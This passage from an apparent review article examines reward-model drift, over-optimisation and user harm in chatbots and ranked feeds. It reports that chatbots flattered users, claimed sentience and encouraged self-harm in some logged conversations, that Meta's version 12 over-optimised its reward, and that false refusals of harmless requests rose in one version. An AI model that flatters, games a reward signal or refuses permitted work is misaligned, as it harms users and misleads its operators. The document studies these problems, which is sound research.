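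| 13 | January 2025 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | February 2025 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | March 2025 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Six of these eight versions raised both measures, according to Nie and colleagues' own figures, although they write that seven did. Only versions 10, 11, 13 and 14 raised both by more than the margin of error. Some of the growth came from a new feature, image generation, which the team credits with the 1.7% gain in breadth in version 9 and with most of the gain in version 10.

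### Old reward models, new conversations

After each dated batch of annotators' comparisons, the team trained a new reward model on everything collected so far. They tested each model on every batch, including later ones. The next table shows how often each model agreed with annotators on the static data, where guessing would score 50%.

| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
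|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| 18 October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| 18 November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| 29 December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

On interactive data, the September model's accuracy fell from 60.8% on its own batch to 50.3%, 50.0% and 51.3% on the next three. A month later, it was therefore no better than chance at predicting which reply an annotator would prefer in a live chat.

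Almost all of the September model's drop in accuracy came by October, and its accuracy then stayed level until the end of December. If tastes were changing slowly, accuracy should have fallen a little further with each batch. Accuracy depended on whether the model had trained on a batch. On the static data, every model scored at least 71.5% on the batches it had trained on and at most 61.9% on the others.

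The conversations may have changed, because each new version produced different replies, image generation launched in September, and the team collected extra data on faults it wanted to fix. Nie and colleagues suggest that results on interactive data were near chance either because the conversations had shifted more or because the task was harder. The team also changed the questions it asked annotators during the project, although it says it kept the guidelines largely constant.

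Memorised labels could produce the same pattern. Nie and colleagues do not state whether they held back part of each batch for testing. Even if they did, having similar conversations or the same annotators in both the training and test sets could have raised a model's score on its own batch. Their three-annotator experiment, described earlier, used a different sample, so the comparison is rough. But if the 60% agreement found there is roughly what a fresh model can achieve on unseen labels, then 57% a month later is a small loss, and the 72.5% overstated the model's accuracy on unseen labels from the start.

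A reversal in annotators' preferences is a less likely explanation. The December model scored about 74% on both the September and December batches. If annotators had come to prefer the kind of reply they used to reject, one model would be unlikely to score well on both batches unless it had memorised the judgements. Asking the same annotators to judge some of the September pairs again in December would have tested this directly.

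### The failure of version 12

Version 12 looked like the biggest improvement of the series by win rate on user prompts. In the A/B test, however, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%). The fall is barely distinguishable from zero, but it contrasts clearly with the predicted improvement. Nie and colleagues attribute the result to over-optimisation.

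The reward model's age may not have been the cause, since hard enough training can exploit even a new reward model. The team finished a reward model on data up to 18 November and released version 12 a week later. The dates suggest that this reward model guided version 12's training, in which case it was nearly new. It also predicted the next batch of data better than either of its predecessors had predicted the batch that followed its own training data.

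The paper also describes a surge of emoji in versions 11 and 12, which the team says it corrected by changing the annotation guidelines and the mix of training data. The detailed results do not show this surge. Emoji appear in 16.7% of version 12's replies, compared with 20.2% for version 10 and 27.8% for version 1, and no figures are given for later versions. Different test prompts might explain the discrepancy, but emoji remain a doubtful explanation for the failure.

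A separate experiment shows why such habits are hard to remove. Nie and colleagues deleted all emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, so emoji could not earn reward directly. The average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The team concludes that the chatbot was copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. The reward may have contributed too, because a cheerful reply can score well even without its emoji.

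After version 12, the team aimed for a win rate of about 60%, set a ceiling of 65%, and treated a large gap between user and internal prompts as a warning. It also stopped using predicted user reactions, which have the biases described earlier, as a direct reward. The chatbot now samples several replies to a prompt, and the predictions only help choose which one it learns to imitate.

The evidence for the ceiling is weak. Version 11 had a win rate of 66.5% on user prompts and was one of the most successful versions. Version 14 reached 68.1% and brought the largest gain in breadth, even though the paper says that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the ceiling. Version 12 stands out more clearly in the gap between the two win rates, which was 27 points for that version and at most 11 for any other. However, a single failure is not enough to establish a reliable threshold.

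A win rate is still more informative than the reward model's average score, which depends on the mix of conversations. Longer conversations received systematically lower scores. When the team selected low-scoring prompts to train on difficult ones, it got four times too many role-play and romantic chats. An operator watching the average score could therefore mistake a larger share of long conversations for a fall in quality.

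### Fresh prompts and the claim of self-correction

The team also measured the effect of old data in an A/B test. It trained two chatbots from the same starting point, one on prompts from the latest version's conversations and the other on prompts from earlier versions' conversations. The chatbot trained on newer prompts had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth. Each prompt contained a fixed conversation history, and training changed only the final reply, so the chatbot with old prompts was trained to continue conversations that an earlier version had shaped.

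This is good evidence that recent prompts help, but it does not show how quickly a reward model goes out of date. Nie and colleagues do not report how old the older prompts were, and they give no margin of error for the two gains.

They also argue that the whole process corrects itself, because problems in one version disappear within a few more versions. False refusals, in which the chatbot declines a harmless request, fit this account. Their rate on internal prompts rose from 17.0% in version 4 to 29.0% in version 5, then fell to 22.0% by version 7 and 14.6% by version 15.

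But these corrections depended on staff, who tracked a dozen measures and changed the data when one got worse. A fault that nobody measured, or that the team was willing to accept, could persist. On MBPP, a test of basic programming, the chatbot's score fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14. The process did not reverse this decline, though it may be a reasonable sacrifice for a conversational product.

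The team measured success mainly by engagement, so the study cannot show whether users were better off. But the rate at which characters broke their instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8, which presumably helped the people who wrote those instructions.

### When the people judging change

Meta's annotators worked to guidelines that hardly changed, but ordinary users have no guidelines and may expect more as AI improves. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, tested this with 1.26 million blind votes from Chatbot Arena, whose users can vote that both replies are bad instead of picking the better one. They used only votes cast between May 2023 and August 2024 on pairs of unchanged models.

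For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs that people judged often in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The choice between the two replies was much steadier, with no trend throughout 2024 in the stronger model's share of the votes that named a winner.

The rise also appeared among returning voters, at 1.90 points a month, so new voters did not account for all of it. However, Chen and colleagues identified voters by network address, which several people can share. Harder prompts could also explain some of the change. The researchers adjusted for language, difficulty and other recorded features, but the vote log did not contain the prompts.

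These results suggest that thumbs ratings go out of date faster than comparisons. In the Bradley–Terry model, a reply gets a thumbs-up when it beats an imaginary reply, and users seem to keep raising the standard of that imaginary reply. If "both are bad" means that even the better reply lost to the imaginary one, the rise in "both are bad" answers from 15.5% to 23.3% is equivalent to raising the standard by about half a point of reward.

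Lowering every score by half a point would not affect the policy. But when an operator pools ratings from different months, the reward model may learn to mark down whatever is new about the latest version's replies, because users judge those replies by the strictest standard. Chen and colleagues removed most of this shift by subtracting the monthly change seen on other unchanged models, which reduced the average rise from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month.

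People also sometimes change their answers when they repeat a comparison. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) analysed responses from 404 people who completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. In each session, participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. Six of the choices came up repeatedly, and participants changed their answers to these 6% to 20% of the time on average, more often when the trade-off was difficult.

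The researchers also fitted small models to each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for participants with the least stable answers and decision patterns than for the most stable group. For three of the four sessions used for training, the error rate also rose with the number of choices made since training. The choices didn't involve chatbots, so these error rates may not apply to ratings of chatbot replies.

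Some participants may have changed their minds, while others were probably tired or undecided. The six choices also appeared twice within each session, so some of the inconsistency need not reflect any change over time. Keswani and colleagues point out that changes of mind and noise need different treatment. Giving recent answers more weight makes sense after a real change of mind, but if the answers are just noisy, old ones are still useful because averaging more answers reduces the noise. The choices alone are often not enough to tell the two causes apart.

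### Retraining for four rounds

In a simulation, researchers can keep the judge's standards fixed and let only the policy change. Wolf and colleagues did this with a 410-million-parameter chatbot, 70-million-parameter reward models, and a 7-billion-parameter model in place of human annotators. In each of four rounds, the chatbot wrote pairs of replies to 1,000 instructions, the annotator model labeled them, and the researchers fitted a new reward model. They then trained the chatbot for 6,000 steps with a very weak KL penalty. They repeated most set-ups eight times with different random seeds.

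They tried three ways of using the accumulated comparisons:

- only those from the newest round
- all of those from every round
- a sample from every round, no larger than one round's data.

In the first round, heavy training pushed the true score below zero once the policy's KL divergence from the original passed about 200. By the fourth round, all three methods prevented this collapse. Pooling all the comparisons gave the highest true scores, especially at KL divergences between 50 and 200.

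Much of pooling's advantage probably came from having more data. By the fourth round, the pooled set was four times as large as either the fixed-size sample or the newest round alone. The fixed-size sample also included old comparisons, but it did only slightly better than the newest round. Gao and colleagues' reward models needed about 2,000 comparisons to do much better than chance, so a study with 1,000 per round would probably favour any method that adds more.

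Combining the reward models themselves was less useful. Averaging the scores or parameters of all the reward models so far worked about as well as using the latest one alone. With reward models of 160 million parameters, averaging the scores came close to pooling the data, but the operator has to run every old reward model during training.

The starting point of each round also mattered. Restarting from the original chatbot was the most reliable. When each round continued from the last policy, the average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues also tried starting each round partway between the previous round's initial and final policies. This improved steadily, but it could not repair the most badly over-optimised runs and still performed worse than restarting.

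Gains shrank after the third round, and every design still showed some over-optimisation after the fourth. Wolf and colleagues also explain why the convergence results from performative prediction generally do not apply here. Those results require the data to change only gradually as the model changes, but a small change in a reward model can greatly change the policy trained on it.

Retraining can also follow an uneven schedule. Ziegler and colleagues planned to collect three-quarters of the additional labels in the first half of training. This would suit a policy that changes most at the beginning.

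### Giving old judgements less weight

The simulated annotator used by Wolf and colleagues never changed its standards, so its old comparisons were as valid as its new ones. With real people, some old comparisons may now be wrong. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, propose reducing the influence of each comparison according to its age:

weight = γ^age

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1, and age is the number of time steps between the comparison and the newest data. With γ = 0.95, a comparison loses half its weight in about 14 steps. If an operator has collected the same amount of data at each of 100 steps, the weights add up to only about 20 steps' worth. The reward model can then follow a change in taste, but it loses much of the benefit of a large data set. A sliding window is a cruder version that gives full weight to recent data and none to the rest.

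Son and colleagues tested the method on a 7-billion-parameter language model, which they trained on comparisons without a separate reward model. To simulate drift, they labeled 10,000 comparisons, using one public reward model up to a certain step and a different one afterwards. When the switch came late and reversed nearly all the answers, discounting improved accuracy on current preferences by as much as 20%. Discounting made little difference when the switch reversed 70% of the answers or fewer, and did no harm when preferences were stable.

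In another test, the labels shifted gradually from the opinions of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. Accuracy was above 60% with discounting and around 55% without it. Adding the date to each prompt, so that the language model could learn the trend, did not help much.

An operator would find γ harder to choose than the researchers did. In one set of experiments, they calculated it from the known date of the switch. Their theoretical formula requires an upper bound on the total change in preferences, which an operator rarely knows.

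Discounting by age also assumes that all preferences change at the same rate. Someone who used to want short answers may now want long ones, but they probably still want them to be accurate. *PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) therefore describes a system designed to forget only what has changed. The system chooses among replies from 21 language models by predicting how a given user will rate each one. When a prediction is unusually wrong, the system becomes less certain about replies with similar features for similar users and tries more alternatives in those cases, but leaves its other estimates unchanged.

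The test used ratings from 1,500 people, with artificial changes in some people's preferences. A model that never updated scored 0.480, worse than the 0.537 from choosing replies at random. Selective forgetting beat sliding windows and uniform discounting by 3 to 10 percentage points, and lowered the score very little when preferences were stable. But the system needs a rating for every reply it chooses, so in most chatbots it would often take a long time to detect a change.

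These experiments and the case for pooling conflict mainly because they assume different kinds of drift. Wolf and colleagues changed only the policy, so discarding old comparisons could only waste data. Son and colleagues reversed people's answers, so keeping old comparisons at full weight could teach the model the wrong preference. Meta's results are closer to Wolf and colleagues' case, since reward models trained on all the batches showed no clear loss of accuracy on the old ones. Chen and colleagues' votes also support pooling comparisons, but they support pooling thumbs ratings only if the operator first adjusts for the rising standard.

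Some judgements remain useful as they age. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) notes that old preference data can record commitments as well as tastes, so someone has to decide which values to keep and which to update. If annotators once agreed that a chatbot should not encourage people to stop taking prescribed medicine, an operator has no reason to halve the weight of that judgement after 14 updates. The operator could discount older ratings of tone and length while keeping safety judgements at full weight, but would have to label the two kinds of data separately from the start.

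## Do users fare worse over time?

To find out whether a policy leaves people worse off, researchers have to compare its users with similar people under a different policy, measure something other than ratings and usage, and wait long enough for any harm to appear. Few studies do all three. Some large experiments on feeds lasted months, but most of these measured political attitudes. Chatbot studies have examined people's relationships more directly, but the main randomised experiments lasted a month or less.

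### What Twitter's ranking selected

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 Twitter users in February 2023. One feed contained the first ten tweets that Twitter's normal ranking would have shown, based on predicted replies, retweets, long pauses and other engagement. The other contained the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants read the tweets from both feeds in random order. For each tweet, they reported its tone, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

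The table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely the answers spread. On a bell curve, a shift of 0.24 SD moves an answer from the middle to a point above about 59% of the answers.

| Measure | Engagement ranking compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in tweets | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed in political tweets | +0.75 SD |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 SD |
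| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's opinion of the other side after reading | −0.17 SD |
| Wish to see such tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wish to see such political tweets | −0.18 SD |

Twitter's own randomised tests had shown that people spent more time on the site with the engagement ranking. But that ranking also showed people political tweets they were less keen to see. This is direct evidence of misspecification, at least if the true objective includes what users say they want. Across all tweets, users slightly preferred those from the engagement ranking, so the problem did not extend to the whole feed.

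The audit measured reactions to single tweets at one point in time, so it cannot show whether anyone's opinions changed lastingly. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed. People often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, and they may write angrier tweets if those spread further. Both effects would make the two feeds more alike, so the audit would understate the effects of engagement ranking. Participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey.

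### The cost of ranking by stated preference

Milli and colleagues then took the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated and built a third feed from the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry, partisan and hostile than those in the engagement feed, and they left readers happier.

However, partisanship fell almost entirely because the new feed contained fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility fell because the feed contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' opinions of the two sides did not differ significantly between the new feed and the engagement feed. Someone who used such a feed for years might be more comfortable and hear even less from their opponents.

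Another version of the feed chose tweets without hostility when several had the same rating, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more from their own side. But the feed no longer relied on users' preferences alone, because someone had to decide that hostility was bad even when a user was happy to see it.

Nobody used either feed, and the engagement ranking had selected about half of the available tweets. With more tweets to choose from, people might have picked civil ones by their opponents.

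### Feed experiments that found no change in attitudes

Most experiments that changed people's feeds have not found that engagement ranking makes users much more hostile, though years of it might be expected to if ten tweets can lower someone's opinion of the other side. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reviews several large experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. Researchers replaced ranked feeds with chronological ones, hid reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. None of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. According to Milli and colleagues, researchers in the chronological-feed experiment took their measurements between two weeks and three months after it started.

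More recently, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues switched users of X (formerly Twitter) between its ranked and chronological feeds. Stray and colleagues report mixed results for engagement and political opinions, and no change in users' feelings towards the two parties.

The evidence on YouTube is similar. In randomised experiments that N. Liu and colleagues published in 2025, short exposure to one-sided recommendations had only limited effects on polarisation. Stray and colleagues caution that results from simulated platforms may not carry over to normal use. Later studies, which Milli and colleagues cite, found that people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links on other sites. Deliberate choice may therefore explain much of this viewing, though critics had long suspected that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers to extreme videos step by step.

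These null results are good evidence that changing one person's feed for a few weeks or months has little effect on how they feel about the other party, but weaker evidence that ranking is harmless. If years of use had already shaped someone's attitudes, three months of a different feed might not reverse them. Changing the ranking for all users would also give authors reason to write differently, and no experiment that changes the feeds of only a small sample can measure that. Finally, political attitudes are only one part of how people fare.

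### A trial on Facebook, Reddit and X

The trial by Stray and colleagues was longer and tested rankings that no platform had offered. Participants installed a browser extension that changed what they saw on desktop computers during and after the 2024 US presidential election. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to the platforms' normal ranking or to one of five alternatives, three of which came from a competition among researchers.

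The polarisation index combined how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other, and how much more comfortable they were with friends from their own party. The experience index measured whether people had recently had a meaningful connection on each site, learned something useful there, been negatively affected, or seen content that was bad for the world. An asterisk marks differences that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

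| Alternative ranking | Polarisation (SD) | Quality of experience (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| More prominence for compassionate, curious or well-reasoned posts | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| The same, with less prominence for insults and outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Political posts replaced with ones that challenge party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Political posts replaced with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
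| Added news from 95 credible outlets of varied politics | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five combined | −0.027* | −0.038* |

The combined effect on polarisation includes a fall of about 1.5 points in the gap between people's warmth towards the two parties. That gap averaged 40 points on a 100-point scale. Stray and colleagues compare the fall to undoing two and a half years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. Taken alone, the fall is not quite statistically significant at the 5% level.

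The evidence that people's experience worsened is stronger than the evidence that polarisation fell, because only the first result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing eight survey outcomes. Stray and colleagues don't know why experience worsened, but they suggest that people may dislike negative news and challenges to their beliefs, or that the new posts displaced ones they valued. The ranking that lowered insults and outrage looks like the best compromise, since it reduced polarisation without significantly worsening people's experience.

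The trial found that the changes to people's feeds had almost no average effect on their well-being, which the researchers measured by asking how often people had felt cheerful, calm, active, rested and interested in their daily lives. The estimated difference was −0.003 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.03.

This result does not show that engagement ranking is harmless. Participants spent only about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites on their desktops, and the extension could not change what they saw on their phones. The trial ran for about six months, but most participants had used an altered feed for only three to four months by the last survey. Only 3,739 people completed that survey, though the dropout rate was similar across rankings.

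The effect on usage was also mixed. With all five alternatives combined, time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day from an average of about 5.5, and time on Reddit fell by 0.20 minutes from about 1.8, but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes from about 3. An engagement-based ranking can therefore be worse for society than an alternative and also hold people's attention less well. The effect on X depended on the alternative, however, and posts chosen to interest both parties reduced time there by half a minute a day.

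### What one conversation with a flattering chatbot does

In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues described earlier, affirming replies made people surer they were right and less willing to repair a conflict. The version published in *Science* in March 2026 adds a third experiment, with 801 participants. It again used invented conflicts, but the researchers told some participants that the reply came from a person and others that it came from an AI.

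This did not significantly change how strongly affirmation affected people. Overall, affirming replies made participants 43% surer that they were in the right and 21% less willing to make amends. In another experiment, a warm, human-like tone had no more effect than a neutral, machine-like one. Labelling replies as AI-generated or making them less chatty would therefore probably not protect people. Affirmation had a stronger effect on participants who considered the adviser objective.

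Cheng and colleagues also tested 11 language models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models sided with the user in 51% of cases in which a Reddit community had judged the user to be in the wrong.

In the invented conflicts, participants received either an affirming reply or one that agreed with the crowd's verdict against them. The difference between the groups therefore combines the effects of praise and of being told one is wrong. Someone who gets a reply that takes no side might fall somewhere in between.

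### Three weeks of flattery

In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used such a neutral comparison and followed people for longer. They randomly assigned 1,364 American adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations with it over three weeks about personal matters in which its agreement could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep.

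At the end of the study, people who used the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used the neutral one (an average of 5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale, a difference of 0.20 SD). They also preferred friends and family over the chatbot for personal advice by a smaller margin. They did not spend less time with others, feel less understood by them, or become less humble about their own opinions, and their emotional well-being was no different.

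Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that a chatbot that always understands makes friends seem less understanding by comparison. People who used the neutral chatbot felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. The gap was only 0.13 points for people who used the sycophantic chatbot. This fits their explanation but does not prove it, since the researchers could not assign how understood people felt. Anger at the people they discussed is another possible explanation, but a separate experiment with 1,099 participants did not support this. In that experiment, a single sycophantic conversation did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's view less.

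The loss of satisfaction was small, and the researchers had preregistered it as an exploratory measure rather than a main outcome. They also took unusual care to strip validating language from the neutral chatbot's replies, so a comparison with an ordinary assistant might have shown a smaller effect. But the chatbots kept no memory between conversations, and an assistant that remembers a user's problems could have a stronger influence. Three weeks is also a short time in a friendship.

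In another experiment, 500 people tried all three versions without labels and picked one to continue with. The sycophantic version was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the 33% expected from an even split. Those who chose it often said it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice. It would probably also have won an A/B test that counted which version people returned to.

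### Does heavy chatbot use make people lonely?

A four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI found that heavier users fared worse, but its design cannot show why (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voice modes, and to personal, impersonal or free conversation.

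People who used ChatGPT for longer each day were lonelier at the end of the study, socialised less and depended on it more emotionally, even after adjustment for their starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might both become lonelier and talk to ChatGPT more, and adjusting for their starting loneliness would not account for the effect of the breakup.

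Every participant also used a chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether using one is better or worse than not using one. On average, loneliness fell slightly over the four weeks, and so did socialising. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the time of year could explain both. Average use was light, at 5.3 minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who talk to a chatbot for hours.

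Advice may also fail to help without doing measurable harm. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, cite a study by Luettgau and colleagues in which people readily followed personal advice from AI, but their well-being did not improve.

### Conversations that went badly wrong

Averages can hide severe harm to a few people. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) studies the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families connected with a chatbot. One of them died by suicide. The researchers had a language model label all 391,562 messages for 28 features, such as romantic interest or suicidal thoughts. On a sample checked by hand, the model agreed with the majority of human reviewers about 78% of the time.

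More than 70% of the chatbots' messages contained sycophancy, which the researchers defined broadly enough to include summaries that repeated the user's point. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas were very important, and in about 21%, the chatbots implied that they were sentient. When a user expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56% of cases, and they encouraged or enabled self-harm in about 10%.

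Moore and colleagues also estimated how much longer a conversation lasted after each kind of message, adjusting for how far into the conversation the message came. After a romantic message from either side, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After a chatbot claimed to be sentient, the remainder was more than 50% longer.

The correlation between long conversations and messages containing romance or claims of sentience does not show that chatbots learned these behaviors because training rewarded long conversations. One reason is that romance may not lengthen conversations at all. Suppose a user has 10 role-play chats of 200 messages each, in which 40% of messages are romantic, and 100 homework chats of 20 messages each, with no romance. A romantic message is then followed by about 100 further messages on average, and any other message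 by about 43. The ratio is more than two to one even though romance has no effect on length, because all the romantic messages are in the role-play chats, which are longer anyway.

Users may also have prompted the chatbot's romantic messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages. A language model could do this because it has learned from fiction and human conversation to match the tone of a conversation. Moore and colleagues accept that romantic messages and claims of sentience could be a cause or a result of heavy use.

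Even if romance did keep people talking, this would show only that a policy trained on conversation length would be rewarded for using it, not that anyone had trained the chatbot that way. The logs don't record the rewards used in training, and chatbot companies often say they do not optimise for time spent. Where the researchers could identify the model, most chats were with GPT-4o, whose flattering update OpenAI withdrew. But GPT-4o was also ChatGPT's main model for much of that time, so it would probably dominate any such collection. The chats with its successor, GPT-5, also contained sycophancy and delusions.

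The sample is also limited because everyone in it had reported harm. Many came through a support group or had appeared in news stories. Without logs from similar people who weren't harmed, nobody can tell whether romance or claims of sentience make harm more likely, or how common such cases are.

### When users endorse what harms them

The feed and chatbot studies both show that behaviour that earns a high reward can differ from what serves people, but users' own judgement is a better guide to the problem in feeds than in chatbots. Twitter's users said they did not want many of the political tweets that its ranking chose, so a survey could reveal the problem. People tend to prefer a sycophantic chatbot, so its flattery would score well in a survey at the end of the conversation. The harm shows up only in other measures, such as how willing people are to apologise or how satisfied they are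 with their friends.

The evidence for lasting harm is uneven. In feeds, the measured effects on political attitudes are small or absent, and the one trial that ran for several months found no change in well-being. For chatbots, the best evidence of cumulative harm is a small drop in social satisfaction over three weeks. The case histories describe much worse outcomes but cannot establish how often these happen or what caused them.

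Tracing harm to a training signal is even harder, because no study has both varied the signal and followed real users' welfare. Ibrahim and colleagues used written instructions to make their chatbot sycophantic, and Stray and colleagues rearranged feeds without retraining the platforms' own systems. Meta's test with hearts varied the training reward, but it measured users' reactions and reply quality, not what happened to users afterwards. Williams and colleagues varied the reward and looked for harm, but only in simulated users.

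A company could close this gap by training two versions of an assistant that differ only in the weight given to user feedback, assigning them to users at random, and asking those users about their lives some months later. Anderson and colleagues point out that platforms rarely find out whether a conversation helped with the problem that prompted it, because ordinary product data don't include the necessary follow-up.

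## How can drift be detected and corrected?

Detecting a faulty reward model usually takes a measure other than the reward, and the right repair depends on the fault. Operators can update an outdated reward model by pooling new comparisons with old ones, but these comparisons omit any harm that users do not report. Including that harm takes a better signal. If no accurate signal is available, operators can train the system less aggressively on the one they have.

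### Why a one-week test can mislead

Pinterest lets people save images, called Pins. Its ranking model predicts how likely someone is to save each Pin, and a later step reorders the feed to spread out similar Pins. The version of this step introduced in 2021 scores whole sets of Pins. In its simplest form, two Pins with relevance a and b and similarity s have a joint score of a²b²(1 − s²). A sofa with relevance 1 and a near-identical sofa (relevance 0.9, similarity 0.9) have a joint score of 0.15. The first sofa and a less relevant lamp (relevance 0.7, similarity 0.2) have a joint score of 0.47, so the lamp is chosen over the second sofa.

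In *Evolution of Multi-Objective Optimization at Pinterest Home Feed* (2026), He, He and colleagues report that when Pinterest removed diversity from the feed, saves rose on the first day, but the effect was negative by the second week. Removing the 2021 algorithm also cut a measure of time spent by more than 2% after the first week. They do not give the size of the first-day rise or any margins of error.

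They add that people who see a narrower feed produce narrower engagement data, which trains the system to narrow the feed further. A small A/B test could miss much of this loop even if it ran for months, because a shared ranking model would still learn mostly from users outside the test.

*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham et al., 2026) presents similar cases collected for a workshop of 26 experts, most of whom were from online platforms. The table adds three of these cases to the Pinterest result.

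| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Pinterest removed diversity from its home feed | Saves up on day 1 | Saves down by the second week |
| Facebook switched off some quality checks for a random group | Views of posts up about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity down after two years |
| YouTube demoted "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the comparison group's after three months |
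| Facebook sent only relevant notifications | Time spent down at first | Time spent up after a year |

Most participants thought such reversals were rare, and that published work overrepresents them because they are interesting. In 95% of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, two weeks of data would have led to the same decision as two months. But two months is short compared with the two years in the Facebook case. Companies also tend to stop tests with very bad early results, so nobody learns how those would have ended. The participants named content quality as one of the few areas where reversals are more common, and a reward based on quick reactions is most likely to be wrong there.

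A short test can also miss an effect even when it gets the direction right. According to the participants, a change to a social feed can take about a month to show half of its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect grows along an exponential curve, only about 15% of it is visible after a week. Detecting an effect that small takes roughly 45 times as many users as detecting the full one.

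### Keeping a comparison group for longer

The direct solution is to keep a random group of users, called a holdout, on the old version for months or years. Facebook's quality checks show why this is useful, because a company that looked only at the first month would have concluded that they were bad for business.

Holdouts require engineers to maintain the old version, and if the new one is better, the people in the holdout go without it. The comparison also becomes harder to interpret over time. A company that makes 50 changes in a year learns their combined effect but not which one caused the harm. Even when an algorithm is fixed, its behavior changes as it trains on new data.

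Companies therefore try to predict long-run results from short-run measures, which creates another proxy that can fail. In one workshop participant's example, a team finds that people active on day 7 are often still active on day 60. The team could then raise day-7 activity by sending everyone a notification every seven days, without making anyone more likely to stay. Predictions from ordinary usage data are riskier still. In a 21-month advertising experiment at the music service Pandora, such predictions sometimes got the direction of an effect wrong.

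An operator that records only usage in a holdout will also miss harm to people who keep coming back. It can survey people inside and outside the holdout about their lives, but any difference is likely to be small. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that ranking changes typically shift well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations, the operator needs about 6,300 answers from each group. For a difference of 0.02, it needs about 39,000.

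Narrower questions work better. Meta has asked users whether they experienced bullying, nudity or misinformation in the past seven days, and changes to ranking often affect the answers. For a chatbot, an operator might ask users whether they regretted following its advice, though this would again miss people who don't connect a harm to the advice.

### How many conversations does an audit need?

An audit can find harm that users have not recognised. Reviewers read a random sample of real conversations and judge them by a written standard, ignoring the users' ratings. The operator has to keep the reviewers' judgements out of the reward, since a policy trained on them would learn to satisfy the reviewers even when they are wrong.

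If a behaviour appears in a share p of conversations, the chance that n random reviews all miss it is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one case, the operator needs:

n ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

For a behaviour in 2% of conversations, this gives 149 reviews. At 0.1% it gives 2,995. A handy approximation is 3 divided by p.

These figures hold only if reviewers recognise every case they read. If they recognise only half, finding the 2% behaviour takes 299 reviews. A reviewer who finds one case also learns little about whether the behaviour is spreading. An operator who wants an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% needs about 23,500 reviews before the change and as many after it.

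Sampling conversations from vulnerable users can sharply reduce the number of reviews needed. Suppose these users account for 2% of all conversations, and a chatbot encourages a harmful plan in 5% of those conversations and in no others. The behaviour then appears in 0.1% of all conversations, so a random audit needs 2,995 reviews for a 95% chance of finding it. An audit of only vulnerable users' conversations needs 59, or 119 if only half of the users selected are actually vulnerable.

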